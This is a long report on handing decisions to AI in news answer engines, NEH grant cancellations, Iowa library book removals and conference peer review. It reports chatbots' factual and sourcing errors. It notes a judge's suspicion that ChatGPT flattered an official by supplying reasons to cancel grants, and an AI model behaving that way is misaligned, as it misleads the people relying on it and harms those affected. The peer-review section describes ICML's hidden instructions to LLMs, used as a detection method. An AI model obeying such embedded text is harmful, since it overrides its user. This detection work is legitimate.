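Readers who say they are uncomfortable with AI restrain a publisher only if they notice the AI and leave because of it. Only 19% of respondents saw AI labels on news every day, and about 15% often or always suspected that a story contained unlabelled AI. A publisher that doesn't disclose its use of AI therefore runs little immediate risk until a chatbot reply left in a story or an invented quotation reveals it. Mandatory labels would make that use visible, which might lead publishers to use less AI, or merely to keep a person involved enough to argue that the AI's part was not "substantial".

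### Why people keep the last decision

Financial pressure, by contrast, encourages automation. Scripps, which owns about 60 local television stations in the United States, announced 268 job cuts in its news departments in 2026 and is automating more of its production with AI. Dean Littleton, who runs its media business, told TV Tech that the stations' core revenue is 30% to 50% lower than 20 years ago (*Scripps' Digital First Approach Brings Increased Focus on AI in the Newsroom*). He promises to move resources from producing newscasts to original reporting and to employ more reporters.

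Online publishers are losing visitors too. In a Reuters Institute survey, 280 media leaders in 51 countries expected search engines to send them 43% fewer readers within three years (Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations, *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*). In the Future Newsrooms Study, 43% of respondents expected AI to lead to newsroom job cuts over the next three years.

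That pressure will fall on checking. Suppose a reporter needs two hours to write a routine story. If AI drafts it in a minute and she needs 40 minutes to verify the draft, the newspaper saves almost 80 minutes. Nearly all the remaining time is checking, so the newspaper can save more only by checking less, which is how Politico and Brown Brothers Media got into trouble.

Weak tools and poor training probably explain why some newsrooms use AI so little. But newsrooms that use it heavily also keep an editor in charge, even though the technology to publish without one already exists. *The Independent*, for example, claims enormous gains from AI and retains human oversight. This suggests that established newsrooms are slow to let AI decide what to publish mainly by choice, because of union pressure and fear of embarrassment. Some publishers with weaker unions and less reputation to protect have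 already chosen differently.

The choice is also easier for a newspaper than for a social network, because an editor can read every article a newspaper prints, whereas Meta handles far more posts than people could ever read. Publishers lose that advantage when they make a different product for each reader or update one by the minute. No editor can approve every personalised home page, and waiting for approval would defeat the purpose of a live summary or an on-demand report. If newsrooms delegate more publication decisions to AI in the next few years, they will probably start with products like these, well before they let it choose the front page of the printed paper.

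## Answer engines: AI chooses which news people see

An answer engine is a chatbot or search feature that replies to a question with a written answer instead of a list of links. Examples include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. For each question, the system picks which reports to draw on and which facts to repeat, and no journalist approves the answer. An editor may put a story about a school in an occupied town on the front page, but a reader who asks a chatbot what happened there will not see that page.

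Readers let AI choose which news they see when they ask a chatbot, and search companies let it choose for their users when they place an AI answer above the links. Newsrooms still make most decisions about what to publish, but AI answers reduce some of their influence over what people read, whether or not they agree.

### One question, five decisions

When asked "Who is the Pope?" in late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis, who had died on 21 April. Leo XIV had already succeeded him. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports these answers.

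The system first has to decide whether to search the web. A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, so a model trained before April 2025 will probably answer "Francis" if it doesn't search. Gemini gave no source for its answer and may not have searched.

If the system searches, it turns the question into search terms and retrieves a few pages. Copilot linked to the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis, which matches a question about popes but is a poor source on who is pope now.

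The model then writes an answer from the retrieved text and its training, choosing which claims to keep. Copilot kept both the claim that Francis was the current pope and the claim that he had died on 21 April 2025.

AI also chooses which sources to name. In one answer, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, for a claim the article does not contain. The researchers had asked it to use Yle's reporting where possible, which may explain why it chose that article. A reader who didn't open the link would have had no reason to doubt the claim.

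The assistants also decide whether to answer at all. They refused only 17 of the study's 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, which found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained web search. Refusing more often would not always help, and the EBU and BBC's accompanying toolkit lists refusing legitimate news questions as a fault.

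Editors can keep control of one of these steps. ChatEurope (2026), a project of European media companies, runs a chatbot that searches only a collection of articles chosen by editors and links to the ones it uses. The team had to make the model rely on those articles instead of its general knowledge. It also chose a slower model because the fastest one left out details. Vague questions can still bring up articles from the wrong period.

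The chatbot received just under 89,700 messages in 16 months, or about 5,600 a month. August 2026 was its quietest month. Many users wanted advice about their own situation, which news articles could not give.

### How many people get news this way

The Reuters Institute's surveys provide the longest series. The six countries are the ones in which it measured the comfort gap.

| Share of respondents | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
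|---|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI for news in the past week, six countries | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Used generative AI for anything in the past week, six countries | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used an AI chatbot for news weekly, *Digital News Report* | | 7% | 10% |
| Saw an AI answer in a search in the past week | | 54% (six countries) | 57% (nine countries) |

ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), a Portuguese account of the institute's latest report, gives the 2026 figures for the six and nine countries. In each of the three years, about one in six people who used generative AI in a given week used it for news. So news use has tripled because more people use AI, and there is little sign that AI users have become more interested in getting news from it.

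The *Digital News Report*, a separate and much larger survey, describes "fast rather than explosive growth" in the use of AI chatbots for news (quoted by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists). Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) attributes the increase mainly to parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and to southern and eastern Europe. Only 1% of respondents called AI their main source of news. Press Gazette noted that the survey found no increase in the UK or the US.

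Other surveys give higher figures for both countries. In the US, 12% of respondents to the nine-country survey had used AI for news in the past week, a share ECO compares to CNN's online reach. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, found that 21% of British adults had used AI for news in the past month, according to Press Gazette's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*. The longer period also counts people who use AI for news only occasionally.

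Far more people come across AI answers while searching. The 54% and 57% are not directly comparable, because the institute added three countries in 2026. Many of these answers have nothing to do with news. Google also turns off AI Overviews for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of articles instead. A search for background on a story can still bring up an AI answer.

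How much power these systems have over what people read depends on whether people also open the sources. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 33% of those who saw AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, and 28% said they rarely or never did. In the *Digital News Report*, only 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of respondents in those countries used chatbots for news at all. Of those who did, a little under half regularly clicked through. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure of one in four for ChatGPT users. All these figures are self-reported.

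Some people also ask AI which outlets to believe. Among people who use AI for news, 28% had asked it to evaluate a source, according to ECO, and 72% said they trusted the answers they got.

### How often the answers are wrong

For the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences, and the broadcasters asked them in 14 languages. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant added its own opinions.

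Researchers found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI answers they reviewed, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
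| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini considerably raises the overall figure, which would be about 34% without it. Its weakness was mainly in sourcing, since all four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22% of answers. Assistants also altered or invented quotations. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them.

The assistants did worst on changing stories, where they often mixed reports from different dates. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

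The study has limits. The raters were journalists at the broadcasters, which compete with these assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. Asking for one broadcaster's reporting gave the assistants an extra way to fail, which may have raised the rate of sourcing problems. The journalists also did not rate ordinary news articles by the same criteria, so there is no human error rate to compare with the 45%.

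The assistants were also improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. It fell even though the later test used free versions, while the earlier one had used paid versions of at least three of the four assistants. But accuracy improved only for Gemini and Copilot.

The study's figures describe the assistants of mid-2025, and companies have since replaced the models it tested. The EBU was still using these figures in July 2026, when it called for AI companies to face enforceable accountability for the accuracy of news answers, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

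### Which outlets the systems cite

An answer can be accurate and still give a lopsided picture if the system always draws on the same few outlets. For *AI's got news for you* (Powell and Jung, 2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools in the UK. Nearly six in ten of ChatGPT's answers cited *The Guardian*, while the *Telegraph*, GB News, the *Sun* and the *Daily Mail* each appeared in fewer than 4%. ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC, the country's most widely used news source.

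The BBC had blocked the software that those two systems use to collect pages. *The Guardian* has a licensing deal with OpenAI and no paywall. The pattern could therefore come from contracts and technical access rather than from anyone at OpenAI preferring one newspaper's politics. Either way, readers get a selection that leans towards one side of the British press and have no easy way to see why.

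Chatbots also misjudge the sources they find. Gemini presented a joke from a satirical programme as evidence when Radio France asked it whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on an article from 2006. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported a more serious error in choosing sources. Chatbots' choices reach readers directly, without an editor having to defend them to colleagues.

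### Apple's summaries and Google's headlines

Two companies went further and replaced the words that publishers use to present their own stories.

In 2024 Apple introduced a feature that used AI to combine several phone notifications into one short summary, shown under the name of the app that had sent them. Two summaries of BBC alerts contained claims that the BBC had not reported. One, that December, falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The other said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship when he had not yet played the final.

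After the BBC complained, Apple at first promised only to make it clearer which notifications were AI summaries. In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back that September, but users had to turn them on, and Apple warned that a summary might change the meaning of a headline.

In December 2025 the technology site The Verge reported that Google was replacing some publishers' headlines in Discover, the feed of articles it shows on phones, with very short AI-written ones. One Ars Technica article had warned readers not to expect Valve's new games machine to be priced like a console. Google's headline for it was "Steam Machine price revealed", although Valve had not revealed a price. Google called the headlines a small experiment, but in January 2026 it told The Verge that they were now a feature and that users were satisfied with them.

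In both cases the publisher risked being blamed for words it had not written. In BBC research cited in the EBU study, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Errors delayed Apple's news summaries by about eight months, but Google took less than two months to turn its experiment into a permanent feature. One reason may be that Apple's mistakes appeared on the lock screen under the BBC's name, where anyone could screenshot them. Summaries were also a minor feature for Apple, which could drop them with little harm to its business. Google's business depends much more on keeping people in its search results and feeds.

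Chatbot errors put even less pressure on a company. Usually only the person who asked sees the answer, and the next person may get a different one, so a newspaper cannot easily find the mistake or demand a correction. Assistants became less likely to refuse questions while evidence of errors grew, and the audience for AI news kept rising.

The clearest sign of caution is that Google restricts AI Overviews on breaking news, where the assistants in the EBU study did badly. Errors therefore seem to have had more effect on where companies use AI answers and what warnings they attach than on how fast the answers spread overall.

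### Lost traffic and the publishers' response

Google sent publishers a third fewer readers worldwide in the year to November 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*. Media leaders expect a further 43% fall over three years. If they are right, a site that once received 100 visitors from Google would receive about 38. AI answers may not explain all of the fall so far, since Google also changes how it ranks ordinary results.

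Surveys give some support to the publishers' fears. According to ECO, the share of generative AI users who say they now use search engines less is 13 percentage points higher than the share who say they use them more. For news sites, the difference is only three points. Publishers may therefore be more likely to lose readers who used to arrive through search than those who visit their sites directly.

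A publisher can block AI companies from collecting its articles, as the BBC has done, but the answers may then use a less careful outlet instead. The choice is harder with Google, because a publisher that withdraws from search altogether loses the visitors Google still sends it. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' work in its AI answers. In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed that Google let publishers keep their articles out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search results.

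Such a rule would put publishers in a stronger position to negotiate payment, and could slow the spread of AI answers if enough publishers withdrew. It would not give them any say over how Google summarises the articles that remain. It could also make the answers worse, because the publishers with the most to gain from withdrawing may be those whose reporting is hardest to replace.

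## Public bodies: chatbots that screened grants and library books

In 2023, officials at a school district in Iowa asked a chatbot which books to remove, and in 2025, officials at a federal agency in Washington asked one which grants to cancel. In both cases a few people had to apply a new rule to a long list in a short time. The answers to such questions affect people who don't know that anyone asked, whereas a wrong answer about the news misleads the person who asked for it.

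### How ChatGPT came to sort humanities grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to fund scholarship, archives, museums and teaching. An application normally goes to a panel of experts, then to the agency's staff and a council of private citizens, and finally to the chair, who follows the council's advice more than 90% of the time. The NEH almost never takes back a grant. Adam Wolfson, who has worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations, according to Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). McMahon heard the lawsuits filed after the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants within a few days in April 2025.

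The cancellations began with orders President Trump signed in January 2025 directing federal agencies to end grants connected with "gender ideology" or with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), efforts to include groups that institutions have tended to exclude. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "not applicable".

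On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants. Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable".

Fox gave ChatGPT each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to begin with "Yes" or "No", add a brief explanation and stay under 120 characters. He did this for 1,162 descriptions, according to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a court filing by some of the scholarly associations that sued. He did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and he later testified that he didn't know how it interpreted the term. Trump's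 orders had not defined it either.

When a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether the two men had reviewed any of the applications, he answered, "We did not." They didn't look at the projects' websites or the experts' assessments either.

Fox combined the grants that ChatGPT had flagged and those that NEH staff had flagged into a list of 1,057 "DEI" grants. He copied ChatGPT's explanations into a column headed "DEI Rationale". He and Cavanaugh then turned to roughly 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and cancelled most of them too because the previous administration had awarded them. In total they cancelled about 1,477 grants, worth more than $100 million, and kept about 40, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

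### What ChatGPT counted as DEI

Some of ChatGPT's answers are easy to follow. It labelled a documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed Black Americans, as DEI because the event had affected Black civil rights. Other answers are baffling, such as labelling a plan to digitise old recordings of Boston Pops concerts as DEI because it would share "valuable cultural heritage". ChatGPT also applied the label to the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a new edition of the laws of ancient Rome. When a whaling museum described a planned exhibition as "inclusive", ChatGPT cited that word as its reason. Fortune (2026) found that one museum also lost a $350,000 grant to replace its heating and air conditioning in the cuts.

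ChatGPT could give these answers without inventing any facts. Almost any project that opens an archive or a building to the public relates "at all" to inclusion, and 120 characters leave no room to explain how weak the connection is. A stronger model might have answered no for the concert recordings, but it would still have had to guess what the officials meant by DEI. It could reasonably have answered yes for the documentary, which the NEH's acting chair did not consider DEI.

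McMahon suspected another cause, that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants and had supplied them to please him. That is possible, but nobody seems to have tested it, for example by running the same descriptions with a definition of DEI. The wording of the question is enough to explain most of the odd answers.

Before he used ChatGPT, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted the results under headings that included "Craziest Grants". He says he later discarded that list. A keyword search cannot give a reason for cancelling a grant. ChatGPT wrote a sentence for each grant that looked like the result of a review, although no person had reviewed the grant.

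### Mason City's library books

In May 2023, Iowa Governor Kim Reynolds signed a law that banned books from school libraries if they described or depicted a sex act. Schools had to prepare for the new school year in August. The school district in Mason City, a small town in northern Iowa, had not checked its library books against this test. Bridgette Exman, an assistant superintendent there, said it was not feasible for staff to read every book.

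The district instead took lists of books that people often try to have removed from libraries and narrowed them to titles that had drawn complaints about sexual content. It then asked ChatGPT whether each book contained a description or depiction of a sex act, and removed the 19 for which the answer was yes. These included Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* and *Friday Night Lights*, Buzz Bissinger's account of a Texas high-school football team.

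ChatGPT had even less information here than it did for the NEH grants. Fox supplied a description, but the district supplied only a title, so the answer depended on what the model had learned about the book in training. That could include reviews and arguments about banning it, and a book's reputation is a poor guide to its contents. People carried out the first step, which introduced its own bias because a novel with a sex scene never reached ChatGPT if nobody had complained about it.

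That August, the magazine *Popular Science* asked ChatGPT about "explicit or sexual scenes" in the same 19 titles, and it flagged only four. The law uses a different test, so these answers do not strictly contradict the ones the district got. But the district's list would have been much shorter if an administrator had phrased the question as the magazine did.

A federal judge blocked the law's book ban in December 2023, an appeals court lifted the block in August 2024, and the judge blocked the ban again in March 2025. Mason City had put the books into storage while it waited for clearer guidance, so it could return them if the rules changed.

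### A vague rule, a deadline and a small staff

Officials in both places had a rule that was hard to apply. Iowa's law was fairly specific, but a school would still have to decide whether a passing reference to a rape amounts to a "description". The orders on DEI gave the NEH almost no guidance. An official who interprets such a rule himself must defend every choice. He can avoid that work by asking ChatGPT, which answers questions about undefined terms as readily as any others, but the rule is still just as hard to interpret.

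They were also short of time. Another of Trump's orders, from February 2025, gave agencies 30 days to review their grants. On 31 March Fox told the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, that "we're getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. The operation took 22 days from the first meeting to the last notices.

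Two people could not have reviewed the grants properly in 22 days. At one hour for each of the 1,162 applications, they would have needed more than 70 working days. But they had time to read the short descriptions themselves, which would have taken one person about 39 hours at two minutes each. Checking ChatGPT's one-sentence answers at 30 seconds each would have taken one person about ten hours.

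| Task for 1,162 grants | Assumed time for each | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full application | 1 hour | 1,162 hours |
| Read the short description | 2 minutes | about 39 hours |
| Check ChatGPT's answer | 30 seconds | about 10 hours |

A lack of time therefore explains why they did not read the applications, but not why they accepted an answer about Boston Pops recordings. Mason City had a better excuse, because the only way to check ChatGPT's answer about a novel is to find the passage. At a day per book, checking the 19 removals would have taken one person about four weeks. But librarians and English teachers had probably read several of the books already, and Mason City could have asked them first.

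None of this required an advanced model. The district used ChatGPT in 2023, and Fox asked only for a yes or no and a brief explanation. Better models may lead officials to trust the answers more, but the tools have been good enough for this kind of delegation for years. The limits are whether officials are willing to rely on them and whether anybody can object.

### Whether the officials or the chatbot decided

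An official can reply that ChatGPT only gave advice. Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". This is nominally the lowest degree of delegation, in which AI suggests and a person decides.

There is little sign that anyone at DOGE treated the answers as suggestions. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed them, and the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Under questioning in January 2026, Fox defended some of the answers, including the one about the Colfax Massacre, saying that the film focused on a single race. But his agreement with ChatGPT under questioning does not show that he had considered the grant before he cancelled it.

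Automation bias may have contributed. But Fox and Cavanaugh were also looking for grants to cancel, so they had no reason to question an answer that supported canceling one.

One senior official, McDonald, reviewed the spreadsheet and saw that some of the explanations failed to show any connection to DEI. He didn't know that ChatGPT had written them. On 1 April he recommended letting those projects continue, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation. A human had therefore reviewed the answers, but he had lost the power to act on his review, even though the law gave authority over grants to the chair and none to DOGE. Fox sent the cancellation notices himself, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

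The final result strengthens the reply. Only about 40 of the roughly 460 grants without a DEI label survived, because the two men had decided to cancel nearly everything from the previous four years. The grants that ChatGPT flagged had no chance, since Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, but most of them would probably have been canceled anyway. ChatGPT determined which grants counted as DEI but had much less influence on how many scholars lost their money.

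In Mason City, by contrast, the district did not want to clear its shelves, and ChatGPT's answer determined whether a book that reached the last stage was kept or removed. Administrators chose the question and could have overruled the answer, but their procedure never called for them to do so. Mason City is the smaller of the two cases but the clearer example of delegation.

### What the court decided

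In court, the government argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. McMahon rejected this on 7 May 2026, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, so it was responsible for them.

She ruled the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. They punished grantees for views the government disliked, which violated the First Amendment. They singled out projects because of race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, which violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. And DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants.

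All three objections would still apply if Fox had read every application in full. The ruling does not forbid an agency with proper authority from using a chatbot to apply lawful criteria. Under the ruling, officials cannot blame the software afterwards, which may make their lawyers more careful. This gives officials more reason to write better questions and record who checked the answers than to stop using chatbots.

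McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. By 30 June the NEH was offering to reinstate grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026). But the order does not require the NEH to pay immediately. Wendy Laura Belcher, a Princeton professor who had received over $600,000 to translate and digitise African stories about the Virgin Mary, told The Daily Princetonian (2026) she would "not be holding my breath".

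The ruling came too late for some grantees to carry out their plans. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the international trade in antiquities. The NEH had required her to take a year's leave to write it, starting on 1 May 2025. That year ended a week before McMahon ruled. DOGE had cancelled the grants in 22 days, and the court ruled on whether DOGE was allowed to do so about 12 months after the first lawsuit.

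The grantees could not have challenged ChatGPT's answers at the time, because nobody told them it had been used. Their notices all gave the same general reasons and did not mention AI. A social network that removes a post in the European Union has to disclose more. When the scholars sued, the government first handed over 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The details emerged only after the court ordered another search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Mason City's method became public because the district described it openly. Other public bodies may have put similar questions to a chatbot without the public finding out, so the two known cases are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

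## Scientific peer review: from forbidden help to official AI reviews

Scientific conferences offer better evidence than public bodies do of how often people hand such judgements to AI. Researchers have analysed tens of thousands of conference reviews, and some organisers have run randomised trials of AI help.

### How a paper is judged

When a researcher submits a paper, several experts read it, list its strengths and weaknesses, and usually score it. The reviewers only advise. At a journal, an editor decides whether to publish the paper. At a large conference, an area chair weighs the reviews, leads a discussion among the reviewers and recommends a decision to more senior organisers. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so these decisions can affect their careers.

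Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that reviewers are usually unpaid and that many are graduate students or junior academics. The number of reviewers has not kept up with the number of papers. Submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Submissions to the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) rose from about 15,000 to more than 30,000 in one year, and the conference nearly tripled its reviewing committee to over 28,000 people.

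ICML now makes many authors review other people's papers as a condition of submitting their own. Area chairs have heavy workloads too. *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026) is an account by an area chair who had to handle 16 papers, more than they had at any earlier conference, and found it hard to fit the work around a job.

### How many reviews AI writes

Reviewers can save time by giving the paper to a chatbot, with or without permission. The best-known estimate of how many do so comes from Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text. It classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), or 21%, as fully AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this industry analysis was not peer-reviewed, but Baumann, Pei and colleagues checked the labels before using them in their own paper, *Stop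 Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026).

Detectors infer from the text alone whether AI wrote a review, and nobody knows the right answer for the ICLR reviews. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which presents a rival detector, compared it with Pangram's on the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers:

| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human, refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
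| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Both detectors find some AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, but they give different estimates of how often AI wrote the whole review, which is the figure that matters most for delegation. Sem-Detect is designed to limit false accusations, so it may miss some fully AI-generated reviews.

False alarms probably explain little of the 21% that Pangram flagged. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged about 3% of human reviews that AI had only polished. If AI polished between 32% and 61% of ICLR's reviews, that error rate would produce roughly 700 to 1,400 false alarms, compared with nearly 16,000 flagged reviews. But a conference that punished every flagged reviewer would still wrongly accuse hundreds of people.

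The rise in AI-generated reviews is clearer than their share in any given year. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) trained another detector on ICLR reviews from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The share of reviews that the detector classed as AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025.

### What reviewers do when AI is banned

ICML banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025. For 2026 it introduced two policies and asked authors and reviewers which they would accept. The conservative policy prohibits LLMs. The permissive one lets reviewers use them to understand a paper, explore related work and polish their own text, but forbids "delegation of judgement and critique". A reviewer may ask an LLM to explain an equation, for example, but not to list the paper's weaknesses.

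To catch people who broke the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file telling any LLM that read it to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. The method catches only careless copying, since a reviewer can avoid detection by finding the instruction or rewriting the LLM's text.

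Kim and colleagues also surveyed reviewers anonymously and ran a sample of reviews through Pangram. The three methods give very different pictures of the reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs:

| Method | Evidence of LLM use under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | 1.5% of reviews |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers |
| Pangram (fully AI-generated or mixed) | 48% of reviews |

The survey left out people the organisers had already caught, and some respondents may not have admitted to using an LLM. Pangram's figure includes some false alarms, as well as reviews that AI only polished. Still, the official count almost certainly misses most violations.

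Reviewers can use an LLM without letting it judge the paper. Under the permissive policy, 15% of reviewers admitted having an LLM identify strengths or weaknesses, and 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review. Far more (41%) had it check technical correctness, which the policy did not explicitly address. Reviewers who thought they had gone too far often blamed their workload or said the boundary was unclear. One admitted that the LLM may sometimes have changed their final judgement.

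### AI feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

Some conferences have made AI an official part of reviewing. ICLR began by using it to critique the reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a system that looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. For example, if a reviewer called an experiment unconvincing, the feedback might suggest naming a further test that would help. Two LLMs drafted the comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed errors and nitpicking, and a fifth formatted the result. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the feedback.

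The researchers randomly chose half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback. The system commented on 18,946 of these and left most of the others in that half alone because they needed no improvement. The paper's abstract rounds the number that received comments up to "more than 20,000". Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments, compared with 9.4% of the control group.

This comparison slightly overstates the system's effect because it leaves out reviews that were already good. Even if nobody revised any of those, the revision rate for the whole group chosen for feedback would be 22%, still more than twice that of the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. But these reviews came from reviewers who had accepted most of their suggestions, and reviewers overall ignored more than four-fifths of the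 suggestions.

Of the papers with at least one review chosen for feedback, 32.3% were accepted, compared with 30.8% of papers with none. A difference of that size could be due to chance, so AI had changed what many reviewers wrote without measurably changing which papers were accepted.

### Official AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI went further in the autumn of 2025, when it gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review one clearly labelled AI review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, who built the system, describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The system examined each paper in five stages: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which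 OpenAI covered as a sponsor.

The AI gave no score or recommendation. It didn't replace human reviewers, since every paper still had at least two human reviews in the first round. The more senior committee members who decided which papers advanced to the second round could read all the reviews.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews' biggest lead was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. In written comments, respondents complained most often about the AI reviews' weak judgement of a paper's novelty and importance.

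Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps partly because a review without a score cannot directly get their paper rejected. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. This is weak evidence about the final decisions because only 12 of the responses about AI reviews came from area chairs. AAAI also gave every paper an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews affected acceptance.

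### How AI reviews compare with human ones

AI seems best at finding specific mistakes. Biswas and colleagues used an LLM to plant 783 flaws in published papers, and their system found 64% of them. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of the problems with a paper's claimed significance. With a single prompt, the same kind of model found 43% overall, so the results depend heavily on how a conference sets up the system. Nobody gave the same papers to human reviewers, but Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews spotted a planted flaw.

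AI is weaker at deciding which papers deserve acceptance. Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers, and the systems were far more lenient than people. OpenAI's GPT model gave an average score of 7.3 and Anthropic's Claude gave 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. The AI scores correlated only weakly with the human ones, at 0.15, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The two AI systems' scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.49.

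The same researchers tested how well scores predicted ICLR's decisions, using 8,015 papers that had both human and AI-generated reviews. When an accepted and a rejected paper are picked at random, the human scores rank the accepted one higher about 82% of the time and the AI scores about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, which makes the human average steadier and may explain part of the gap.

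Agreement with the decision is also an imperfect test of quality, because area chairs base their decisions partly on these scores and the decisions are not very consistent. Thakkar and colleagues recount that when NeurIPS, another large conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. An AI reviewer that disagrees with one committee may be no less accurate than a second committee would be.

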